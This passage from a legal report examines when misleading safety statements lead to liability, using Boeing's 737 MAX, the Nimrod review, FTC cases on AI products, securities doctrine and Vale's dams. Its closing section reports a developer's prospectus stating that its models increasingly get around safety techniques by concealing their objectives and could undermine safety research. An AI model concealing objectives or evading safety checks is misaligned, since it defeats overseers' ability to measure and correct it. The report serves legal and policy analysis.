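The EU gives honest reporters more protection. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report certain safety events within 72 hours. Governments may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach of the law that they learn about only from such a report, unless national criminal law applies. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report either. These protections do not apply if the person committed wilful misconduct, or showed both a severe disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility. An engineer who reports forgetting the valve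 test should therefore be safe from dismissal for it, but one who reports knowingly signing for tests that never took place should not expect the same protection.

### Boeing's $3.1 million penalty

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA then examined Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and the factory in Wichita, Kansas, where Spirit AeroSystems built the fuselages. It found that the companies had violated their quality systems hundreds of times between September 2023 and February 2024. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines totalling $3,139,319, which it described as the legal maximum.

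Two of the other allegations concerned what Boeing presented to the regulator. One was that the company had submitted two aircraft for airworthiness certificates when they were not airworthy. The other was that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague to sign off a 737 MAX to meet Boeing's delivery schedule, although the colleague had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. The colleague belonged to a unit of Boeing employees whom the FAA authorises to do some of its work. Signing off the aircraft under that pressure would have added a false assurance of compliance to the original departure from the standards in the factory.

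Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but the payment became public only that September, when the FAA told Reuters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led an investigation of Boeing, had already called the fine inadequate and said the company could absorb such sums as a cost of doing business. His criticism seems fair, since the NRC proposed a larger penalty over the single reactor at Davis-Besse and a new 737 MAX sells for many times the fine. The FAA's control over production mattered more to Boeing. After the blowout, the agency capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and did not let the company raise the rate to 42 until October 2025.

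### The Nimrod safety case

British military aircraft are outside this civil system. When the RAF's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, the Ministry of Defence both operated the fleet and regulated its airworthiness. BAE Systems and a ministry project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*.

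Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel caught fire on an exposed hot-air pipe shortly after a Nimrod had refuelled in the air. The safety case covered fuel leaking near hot pipes but rated a leak from the fuel system as "improbable", defined as happening only once or twice in the life of the fleet. The RAF's board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. The ministry's own maintenance data contradicted the safety case, so no new research was needed to discover the mistake.

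The document was also unfinished when BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, with more than 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives had given the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports, and the ministry accepted it.

Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He traced many of its faults to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as a documentary exercise instead of an analytical one, since the people involved were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. The safety case was the best chance to find a hazard that had been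 in the design for decades.

The leak rating was materially inaccurate on any reasonable test, but the ministry had no outside regulator that it could have misled. The result was mostly public criticism. Haddon-Cave named individuals at the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and the RAF moved serving officers to posts without safety duties, according to The Independent.

The review made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The most important concerned who regulates airworthiness. In April 2010, a month after retiring the last Nimrod MR2s, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to make and enforce airworthiness rules separately from the people who run the aircraft. The ministry also made named senior officers personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft under their command, so that responsibility could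 no longer be lost among committees and contractors.

Haddon-Cave also proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", partly because the old name encouraged people to assume that an aircraft was safe. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the qualities he wanted: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The new authority kept the old name and still requires a safety case for each type of military aircraft.

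## What did the Boeing 737 MAX cases decide about misleading safety statements?

Courts have decided very little about whether Boeing's statements on the 737 MAX broke the law. Boeing admitted in one settlement that it had deceived the FAA, but admitted nothing in a separate settlement over what it told the public. The only person to stand trial was a former Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him. The two settlements are still worth comparing because they involved the same software, but one concerned an inaccuracy and the other an overstatement.

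### What Boeing told the FAA

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and they made the nose pitch up in tight, high-speed turns that airline pilots would not normally fly. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

Two groups at the FAA needed to know about MCAS. One decided whether the design met airworthiness standards. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the earlier 737 would need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. A pilot could complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, but Level D generally required a session in a full-flight simulator. Boeing wanted no more than Level B, so that airlines already flying the 737 could switch to the MAX cheaply.

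Boeing admitted these facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). In June 2015 its staff told the training group that MCAS could activate only in that high-speed turn, which was true of the original design. Boeing later lowered the minimum speed at which MCAS could activate from about 0.6 times the speed of sound to 0.2, so the range included take-off and landing speeds. Boeing told the airworthiness group about this change but not the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

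Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX led the team that was supposed to keep the training group informed. He discovered the change on 15 November 2016, when MCAS activated at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it was not a lie, since nobody had told them. An American nuclear licensee in Boeing's position could have broken the rule on accurate information even before the pilot discovered the change, because that rule covers innocent mistakes. The crime that prosecutors later alleged against Boeing required intent to defraud, and they alleged that it began that month.

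The two pilots did not tell the training group about the discovery. When one of its members asked about the simulator flight soon afterward, the chief technical pilot did not mention the wider range. Over the next two months he twice asked the group to delete MCAS from its draft report. In January 2017 he reminded the group of an earlier decision to leave MCAS out because it was "way outside the normal operating envelope". That description was fair for the original software, but Boeing was about to sell a different version.

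### How the omission reached the cockpit

The training group published its report in July 2017, specifying Level B training and omitting any mention of MCAS. Manufacturers had to include certain information from such reports in the manuals and training materials for American airlines, so the omission carried over. Pilots began flying the 737 MAX with manuals and training that did not mention the software.

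Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The training group learned about MCAS's wider range only after the first crash. The second Boeing pilot, by then chief technical pilot, falsely told a member of the group that he had not known about it either.

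### The 2021 agreement

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the government under 18 U.S.C. 371. The offence covers an agreement to obstruct a government agency's work by dishonest means, so prosecutors could rely on the pilots' silence and half-truths as well as on outright false statements. They deferred the prosecution, as they had with the operator of Davis-Besse, and agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

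The payments are set out below beside those in the later agreement of 2025.

| Payment | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Families of the crash victims | $500 million | A further $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety programmes | No set amount | At least $455 million |
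| Total | About $2.51 billion | About $1.14 billion |

The 2021 total overstates the punishment, because it included money Boeing had already paid to airlines and the fine was less than a tenth of it. Prosecutors based the fine on Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training, $243.6 million. Federal sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of one to two times that figure, and prosecutors chose the minimum. A fine equal to the saving removes the profit from a deception but adds no further penalty, so it deters only a company that expects to be caught or fears the other consequences of an accident.

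Prosecutors also decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor, partly because other Boeing employees had told the airworthiness group about the wider range. That disclosure did not excuse deceiving another office of the same agency.

### The one trial

In October 2021 prosecutors indicted Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had made the discovery in the simulator. They charged him with fraud involving aircraft parts and with wire fraud against airlines, alleging that he had hidden information from the airlines to help Boeing sell aircraft. They did not charge him with the conspiracy that Boeing had admitted.

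Judge Reed O'Connor, who also presided over the Boeing case, dismissed the second set of charges because he did not consider MCAS an aircraft "part" under the statute. Boeing had agreed in its settlement that MCAS was a part. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted Forkner of the four wire fraud charges. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about the change, that he thought what he saw was a simulator fault, and that the company had made him a scapegoat.

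Forkner's acquittal does not legally contradict Boeing's admission, since the charges were different and the jurors needed only a reasonable doubt to acquit. But it suggests treating facts that a company admits in a settlement with some caution. Boeing had strong reasons to avoid a trial, and its admission could not be used to convict Forkner, who had not agreed to it.

### Breach, a rejected plea and dismissal

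The 2021 agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. In May 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) explains that prosecutors found Boeing in breach of its 2021 deferred prosecution agreement because it had failed to extend its anti-fraud controls to its factories, not because it had told the FAA a new lie. A Boeing employee must certify that each new aircraft conforms to its design, and relies on the factory's records to do so. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing's own assessments warned that out-of-sequence assembly work could lead it to deliver nonconforming aircraft. Boeing treated this as a safety risk and did not involve its compliance staff, who might have asked whether the certifications could be false.

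No court ruled on whether Boeing breached the 2021 agreement, which left that decision to prosecutors. The parties later agreed that the explanation of the breach represented only the prosecutors' views.

Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty to the original charge. O'Connor rejected the deal that December, objecting that it used diversity criteria to choose a monitor and gave the court too small a role. He then set a trial date, but before the trial began, prosecutors signed the non-prosecution agreement of May 2025 and asked him to dismiss the charge. Boeing again admitted the facts and acknowledged that they amounted to a crime. Its total fine rose to $487.2 million, which prosecutors considered the legal maximum, and it agreed to hire a compliance consultant.

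O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025 with evident reluctance. He complained that Boeing was now supposed to fix a dangerous culture "by retaining a consultant of its own choosing", according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. But he found that prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had given real reasons for dropping the case, so he concluded that he could not refuse.

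Boeing therefore faces no criminal charge over MCAS in late 2026, but the agreement is still in force. It lasts two years from the signing or the consultant's hiring, whichever came later. Prosecutors can bring the charge back if they decide Boeing has breached the agreement. When it ends, senior executives must certify that Boeing met its obligations. A knowingly false certification could lead to prosecution under 18 U.S.C. 1001, the law on false statements to the government.

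### The families' objections and the prosecutors' reply

Some of the victims' families challenged these agreements under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which gives victims the right to confer with prosecutors and to be treated fairly. They first objected to the government's secrecy. In February 2020 the Justice Department told a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines families that it was not criminally investigating Boeing, although it was. It later apologised for what it called an internal miscommunication. The families learned of the 2021 agreement only after prosecutors had made it.

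O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that the families were crime victims because Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. No other ruling in the criminal case linked the deception so closely to the deaths. In February 2023, he found that prosecutors had violated the families' right to confer. He attributed the violation to a legal error about who counted as a victim, and held that he had no power to change the agreement.

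The families also objected to the statement of facts that Boeing and the prosecutors had agreed on. In their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), Naoise Connolly Ryan and other relatives called the agreed version "limited" and asked the court to consider additional facts before accepting the guilty plea.

The families objected that the 2025 agreement betrayed the public interest and that prosecutors had misled them about it. They had understood from a video call that the judge would rule before any agreement took effect. Prosecutors signed before he ruled, and committed not to prosecute even if he refused to dismiss the charge. The families also argued that the time limit for prosecution had run out, so prosecutors could not carry out the threat to revive the case.

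Prosecutors answered that they had consulted the families and had never promised to wait for the judge. They told O'Connor that Boeing had improved and that the FAA was watching it more closely. They also preferred guaranteed payments and reforms to the risk of losing at trial, which seemed plausible after Forkner's acquittal.

The federal appeal court that covers Texas sided with the prosecutors in March 2026. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the judges held that:

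- the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot, because Boeing's breach had released prosecutors from it;
- prosecutors had conferred with the families in 2025 and had not misled them;
- prosecutors could still revive the charge if Boeing broke the new agreement; and
- the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest.

In 2023, the same court had rejected the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement as premature. Their lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that it had now rejected the same challenge as too late. His frustration is understandable, because the court never decided whether judges can set aside an agreement that prosecutors negotiated in violation of victims' rights. It refused a rehearing in May 2026, and its decision took effect in June.

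### What Boeing told the public

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, brought a separate case over statements Boeing made after the crashes. The SEC (2022) issued one order against the company and another against Dennis Muilenburg, who was chief executive when Boeing made the statements.

On 27 November 2018 Boeing issued a press release that Muilenburg had edited and approved. It highlighted facts from an Indonesian government report that pointed towards pilot error and poor maintenance, and assured readers that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". By then Boeing's Safety Review Board had told senior management that unintended activation of MCAS was an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing, according to ISS Governance's *December 31st deadline approaching in $201 million Boeing SEC Fair Fund*.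 The press release did not mention this finding or the software redesign that Boeing had already started.

In April 2019, about six weeks after the second crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that there had been "no surprise or gap" that slipped through certification, and that Boeing had gone back and confirmed that it followed its normal steps. The SEC found that he knew of information calling parts of the MCAS certification into question.

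Both orders rest on sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933, which cover misleading statements and deceptive practices in the offer or sale of securities. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that negligence is enough to violate either provision. NYU's *The Boeing Company*, an entry in a database of SEC cases, quotes the order against the company as citing a "failure to exercise reasonable care". The SEC's chair went further in public, accusing Boeing and Muilenburg of misleading investors "despite knowing about serious safety concerns". Because the agency charged only negligence, it did not have to prove that either of them meant to deceive anyone.

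Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, and both accepted orders not to violate these provisions again, without admitting or denying the findings. Because they settled, no court considered whether "as safe as any airplane" was a factual claim or puffery. The phrase sounds like a boast on its own, but it is much harder to defend when the company's own reviewers have just found a safety problem in the aircraft it describes.

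Boeing thus paid almost as much for carelessly misleading investors as it was originally fined for intentionally deceiving the FAA. Unlike that fine, the SEC's penalties went into a fund for investors. In March 2026 the SEC ordered the fund to pay out (*Order Directing Disbursement of Fair Fund*, 2026). Passengers who boarded a 737 MAX because of the same assurances have no claim on the fund.

Private lawsuits may yet produce a ruling on Boeing's statements. The pilots' union at Southwest Airlines alleges that Boeing falsely assured it during contract negotiations that the aircraft was safe. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to stop that case (Brill, *Justices Reject Boeing Bid To Weigh Union's 737 Max Suit*, 2026). Investors are also suing Boeing and Muilenburg over their statements after the crashes. In May 2026 an appeals court agreed to review whether those investors can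 sue as a group (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit*, 2026).

### What Congress changed

Congress did not wait for the courts. In December 2020 it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tells the FAA to require certain disclosures from makers of large airliners. They include:

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots;
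- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it;
- any failure that the manufacturer expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results; and
- any new information or design change that would materially alter what the manufacturer has already submitted.

MCAS fits the first two descriptions almost exactly, and its wider speed range would probably have fallen under the last. The FAA must also ensure that flight manuals describe systems that act without a pilot's command and include instructions for crews when one malfunctions. Under this law, Boeing and the training group could not simply have agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals.

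The sanctions apply only to knowing violations. Forkner did not learn of the wider range until November 2016, but some Boeing engineers already knew. It is unclear whether their knowledge would make the company's earlier silence a knowing violation. An individual who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf must lose any airline transport pilot certificate, which airline captains need. That is a serious threat to a technical pilot who hopes to fly for an airline, as Forkner did after leaving Boeing.

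The threat to the company is weaker. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and Boeing estimated its saving from avoiding simulator training at $243.6 million. Unless the FAA could count hundreds of separate violations, a manufacturer in Boeing's position would have more to fear from prosecution or a grounded fleet than from this penalty.

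## When does general law treat a public safety claim as deceptive?

In the United States, general deception law consists mainly of consumer law, which protects people who buy a company's products, and securities law, which protects people who buy its shares. They differ most in what the accuser must prove about the company's state of mind.

### The FTC's test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the policy statement that the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if:

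- it contains a representation or omission that is likely to mislead;
- it would mislead consumers who act reasonably under the circumstances; and
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what those consumers do or decide.

The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone was actually deceived. If the company aimed its claim at a particular group, such as hospital managers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It also presumes that safety claims are material, so a company accused of exaggerating its product's safety will rarely succeed by arguing that the claim did not matter to customers.

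The policy statement's examples of deceptive practices include selling hazardous products without adequate disclosure and failing to perform promised services. A company can therefore commit deception by departing from a practice it promised to follow. If it sells a maintenance contract that promises monthly pump tests and then tests quarterly, it has misled its customers, even if the promise was sincere when it made the sale.

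### Evidence must come before the claim

The FTC's 1984 substantiation rule requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Suppose a manufacturer advertises that its pumps start 999 times out of 1,000 but has never tested them. Even if a laboratory later confirms the figure, the advertisement was deceptive when it ran, because customers assume that a company that states such a figure has measured it. The NRC reasons similarly when it refuses credit to a reactor operator that carries out a missing safety evaluation only after inspectors notice the gap.

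The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the claim. The FTC considers the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. A company that says "tests show" must have at least the tests it refers to.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The company claimed the scanners detected all weapons while ignoring harmless items such as binders, laptops and water bottles, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Evolv Technologies Over Alleged False Claims About AI Security Scanners*. It said artificial intelligence made them different from ordinary metal detectors.

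In a November 2024 complaint, the FTC cited a school where a student carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner in October 2022 and stabbed another student. Staff then raised the scanner's sensitivity so that it would catch similar knives, and half of its alarms were false. Neither setting supported Evolv's claim that the scanner could both detect weapons and ignore harmless items.

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, supported the case. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) says the first count accused Evolv of making "false and unsubstantiated claims" about how well the scanner worked. Falsity and lack of substantiation are separate theories. The knife is evidence that the claim was false, but the FTC could also have won by showing that Evolv lacked adequate tests when it made the claim.

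Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. The order bars Evolv from misrepresenting its products' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. According to DataGuidance, it also bars Evolv from misrepresenting the results of any testing and any material aspect of performance, including the use of AI. Certain schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them.

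Evolv paid no fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the part of the FTC Act used against Evolv does not let the agency recover money for consumers, and the Act generally provides no civil penalty for a first deceptive claim. However, Evolv is now under a court order and risks being held in contempt if it exaggerates again.

### Pieces Technologies' error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Like other generative AI, the software can "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false statements. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", and at least four large Texas hospitals were feeding it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General.

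The state investigated under its consumer law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate. It did not announce its own error rate, so there is much less public evidence against Pieces than against Evolv. Pieces denied any violation and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement.

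Even without a rival figure, we can calculate how much evidence the claim needs. To say with 95% confidence that the rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would need experts to check a random sample of roughly 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size would still come up clean about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 10,000 would be weak evidence, because it would occur more than a third of the time even if the true rate were ten times the limit Pieces advertised.

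The number also depends on what counts as "severe". If an invented allergy counts as severe but a wrong dose only as "moderate", the rate falls without any improvement in the software. The September 2024 settlement addresses this by requiring Pieces either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have an independent auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

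The settlement, an "assurance of voluntary compliance", lasts five years and included no fine. Pieces said the state could rescind it on request after one year. These terms are mild, but the duty to define a metric would be useful well beyond hospitals, because AI companies often invent their own measures of safety and then report doing well on them.

### The FTC's position in 2026

When it announced the Evolv case, the FTC said that "claims about technology – including artificial intelligence – need to be backed up". The agency kept bringing such cases after Ferguson became chairman two months later. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was only 53% accurate on general text in independent tests, little better than chance. Its order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

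The FTC has retreated from more ambitious legal theories. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake product reviews. The FTC had held Rytr responsible for what customers might do with the tool, but it now considered that complaint legally inadequate and the order a burden on innovation. The same month, an executive order told the FTC to issue a policy statement on how deception law applies to AI models. This instruction mainly targeted state laws that require changes to models' truthful outputs, and it did not exempt companies from the ordinary rule against false claims about their own products.

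The FTC thus entered 2026 with no special standard for AI safety claims. It still applied its general deception test and preferred simple cases. A false accuracy figure remains easy to challenge, but contesting a developer's claim to have managed catastrophic risks responsibly would be much more ambitious, and the FTC has not yet brought a case of that type.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

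Many large AI developers have their headquarters in California, where the Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice violates the law if it meets any one of these three criteria.

Under the **unlawful** branch of the Unfair Competition Law, a plaintiff can generally sue a company that breaks another law, such as a safety statute, in the course of business, even if that other law gives private people no right to sue. The plaintiff can't do this if the legislature has barred such suits or expressly permitted the conduct.

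A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. California's courts disagree about the test in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to victims against the company's reasons, and others ask whether the practice conflicts with a policy that legislators have adopted. A third group uses a test like the federal one. As the FTC explains the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers.

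Under the **fraudulent** branch, the plaintiff must show that members of the public are likely to be deceived. The plaintiff does not have to prove fraud in the usual sense, and the company's honest belief is no defence.

Suppose a developer tells customers that specialists review every new model for dangerous abilities, but it skipped the review for its latest one. The statement is likely to deceive, so it falls under the fraudulent branch. If another statute required the review, skipping it is also unlawful. If the developer had said nothing and no statute applied, a plaintiff could use only the unfair branch and would have to persuade a judge that the harm from releasing an unreviewed model outweighed the benefits.

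Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property, and can win only the return of what the company took from them and a court order to stop the practice. A person who used a free chatbot may therefore have no claim. The state's Attorney General and certain local prosecutors need not show any loss, and can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts used this law and a companion advertising law to penalise Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each deceptive communication about the risks. The penalties totalled $302 million after an appeal, while the Evolv case led to none.

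### Is a safety report advertising?

AI developers make many of their safety claims in technical reports and policy documents, which do not look much like advertisements. This matters because the US Constitution gives commercial speech less protection than scientific or political debate. A company can be liable for an innocent falsehood in an advertisement, but the same falsehood would be very hard to punish in an essay on public policy.

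The FTC's deception power covers only commercial speech. According to the Federal Register (2016), the FTC traditionally decides what qualifies by using factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The FTC allowed that case to proceed even though it concerned a newspaper piece that was headed as a discussion of cigarettes and science and written as an opinion on a medical study.

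California's Supreme Court went further in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to university officials. The court narrowly held that these were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual statements about its own operations to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling, and Nike settled.

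A developer's report on its own model seems closer to advertising than Nike's letters were, since it describes the product and comes out when the product goes on sale. The developer could reply that it wrote the report for researchers and that punishing honest errors would make companies publish less. That reply has some force when the report discusses whether AI might one day seek power, but less when it states that the model passed a particular test.

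### What investors have to prove

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under a 1934 statute, is the main American rule against securities fraud. An investor who sues a company under it must prove:

1. a material misrepresentation or misleading omission;
2. that the company knew it was misleading or, in the federal appeals courts' view, was reckless about it;
3. a connection with buying or selling securities;
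4. that the investor relied on it;
5. a financial loss; and
6. that the deception caused the loss.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For shares traded on a large exchange, courts normally presume that investors relied on the deceptive statement, on the theory that the share price reflects everything the company has said publicly. To show that the deception caused their loss, investors usually point to a fall in the price when the truth came out.

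The SEC does not have to prove that investors relied on a misleading statement or lost money because of it. If it cannot prove knowledge or recklessness, it can use the negligence provisions it applied to Boeing's statements about the 737 MAX. Private investors cannot use those provisions, and proving knowledge or recklessness is often the hardest part of their case. An engineer's alarming memo helps them only if they can connect it to the people responsible for the public statement.

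### When is a safety statement too vague?

The fast food company Yum! Brands owned KFC's restaurants in China. In 2010 and 2011, tests found drug residues in chicken from one of its suppliers, and Yum did not tell investors. Its share price fell after Chinese television reported on the problem in late 2012. Investors sued, citing the company's statements that it had strict food safety standards.

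In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by investors. The court found Yum's general statements about its standards too vague to mislead a reasonable investor, and it read the company's code of conduct as a statement of aspirations, not a guarantee that everyone followed it. Yum had not said that all its chicken passed every test, a claim that laboratory results would have contradicted.

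In April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The company had repeatedly told investors that safety was its first priority, and it had published accident rates that investors said were false. In 2012 a judge refused to dismiss the investors' lawsuit, and the parties later settled for $265 million.

Massey's slogan, "Safety is our first priority", was about as vague as "we have strict standards". The difference was that Massey had supported its slogan with numbers. A company that wants investors to believe its safety record is better than its competitors' cannot easily argue later that investors should have ignored what it said.

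### Half-truths and silence

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a company generally has no duty to tell investors every important fact. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and an international limit on sulphur in ship fuel threatened demand for the oil. Investors complained that the company had not discussed the limit, although SEC rules required it to disclose known trends of that kind.

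The court unanimously held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak. The investor must identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. The court compared a child who does not mention having eaten a whole cake with one who tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert.

A developer that has never mentioned outside testing does not violate this part of the rule by hiding a bad result. But if it announces that outside experts tested the model and leaves out that they found it dangerous, it has told a half-truth. This gives a cautious company some reason to say less, which is one argument for mandatory disclosure laws.

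### Opinions that imply facts

Safety documents often contain judgements such as "we believe that the remaining risk is low". Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong.

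An opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it includes a false fact, or if it misleads by leaving out facts about its basis. A company would include a false fact if it said "we believe the model is safe because it passed all 12 tests" when the model passed only nine. Omissions can mislead because people make assumptions about what an opinion is based on. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will assume it has looked into the question sensibly. The statement may mislead them if the company never asked a lawyer, or if it knew that the government disagreed.

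Omnicare did not have to disclose every doubt, because reasonable investors know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence. Leaving out one junior engineer's objection would not normally make a positive safety judgement misleading. It would be much harder to defend leaving out that the whole team responsible for the tests had advised against release. The appeal court in the North Anna case made a similar distinction, excusing an honest, careful opinion about a geological fault but not an insincere one.

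*Omnicare* concerned a different statute, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, but several appeals courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

### Vale's certified dams

On 25 January 2019, a mining waste dam owned by Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Vale is one of the world's largest iron ore producers, and its shares trade in New York. Brazilian rules required it to obtain regular declarations from auditors that its dams were stable. In its sustainability reports, Vale told investors that it followed the strictest international practices and that all its dams had been certified stable.

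Engineers measure a dam's stability with a "factor of safety", which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. Experts whom Vale consulted had recommended a minimum of 1.3 for the type of failure that most worried them. Auditors calculated a factor of about 1.09 for the Brumadinho dam but still signed the declaration.

In April 2022 the SEC sued Vale, alleging that it had manipulated safety audits, obtained fraudulent declarations and replaced auditors who raised doubts. The certificates existed, so Vale could say that its claim to have them was literally true. But investors would understand a certificate to mean that an independent engineer had found the dam stable by a respectable standard. If the SEC's allegations were right, Vale knew that this had not happened.

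The SEC's original complaint alleged intentional fraud. In March 2023 Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million, including a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in gains and interest, without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement covered only the negligence provisions and rules on accurate reporting, and the SEC dropped the more serious charges. As with Boeing, no court decided whether the company had lied. But the case shows that the SEC will treat a sustainability report as a statement to investors, and that a company cannot rely on an auditor's signature for protection if it knows the audit was unsound.

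### Anthropic's prospectus

Until recently, securities law applied to few public statements by specialist AI developers, because most of them were private companies. That changed in November 2026, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic had published its prospectus in October.

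Anthropic's prospectus contains few of the confident assurances that got Boeing and Vale into trouble. The company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic increasingly uses its models to carry out its safety research, and it warns that misaligned models could undermine that work.

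Anthropic similarly concedes that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also presents its safety positions as a business risk that could lead to "political backlash".

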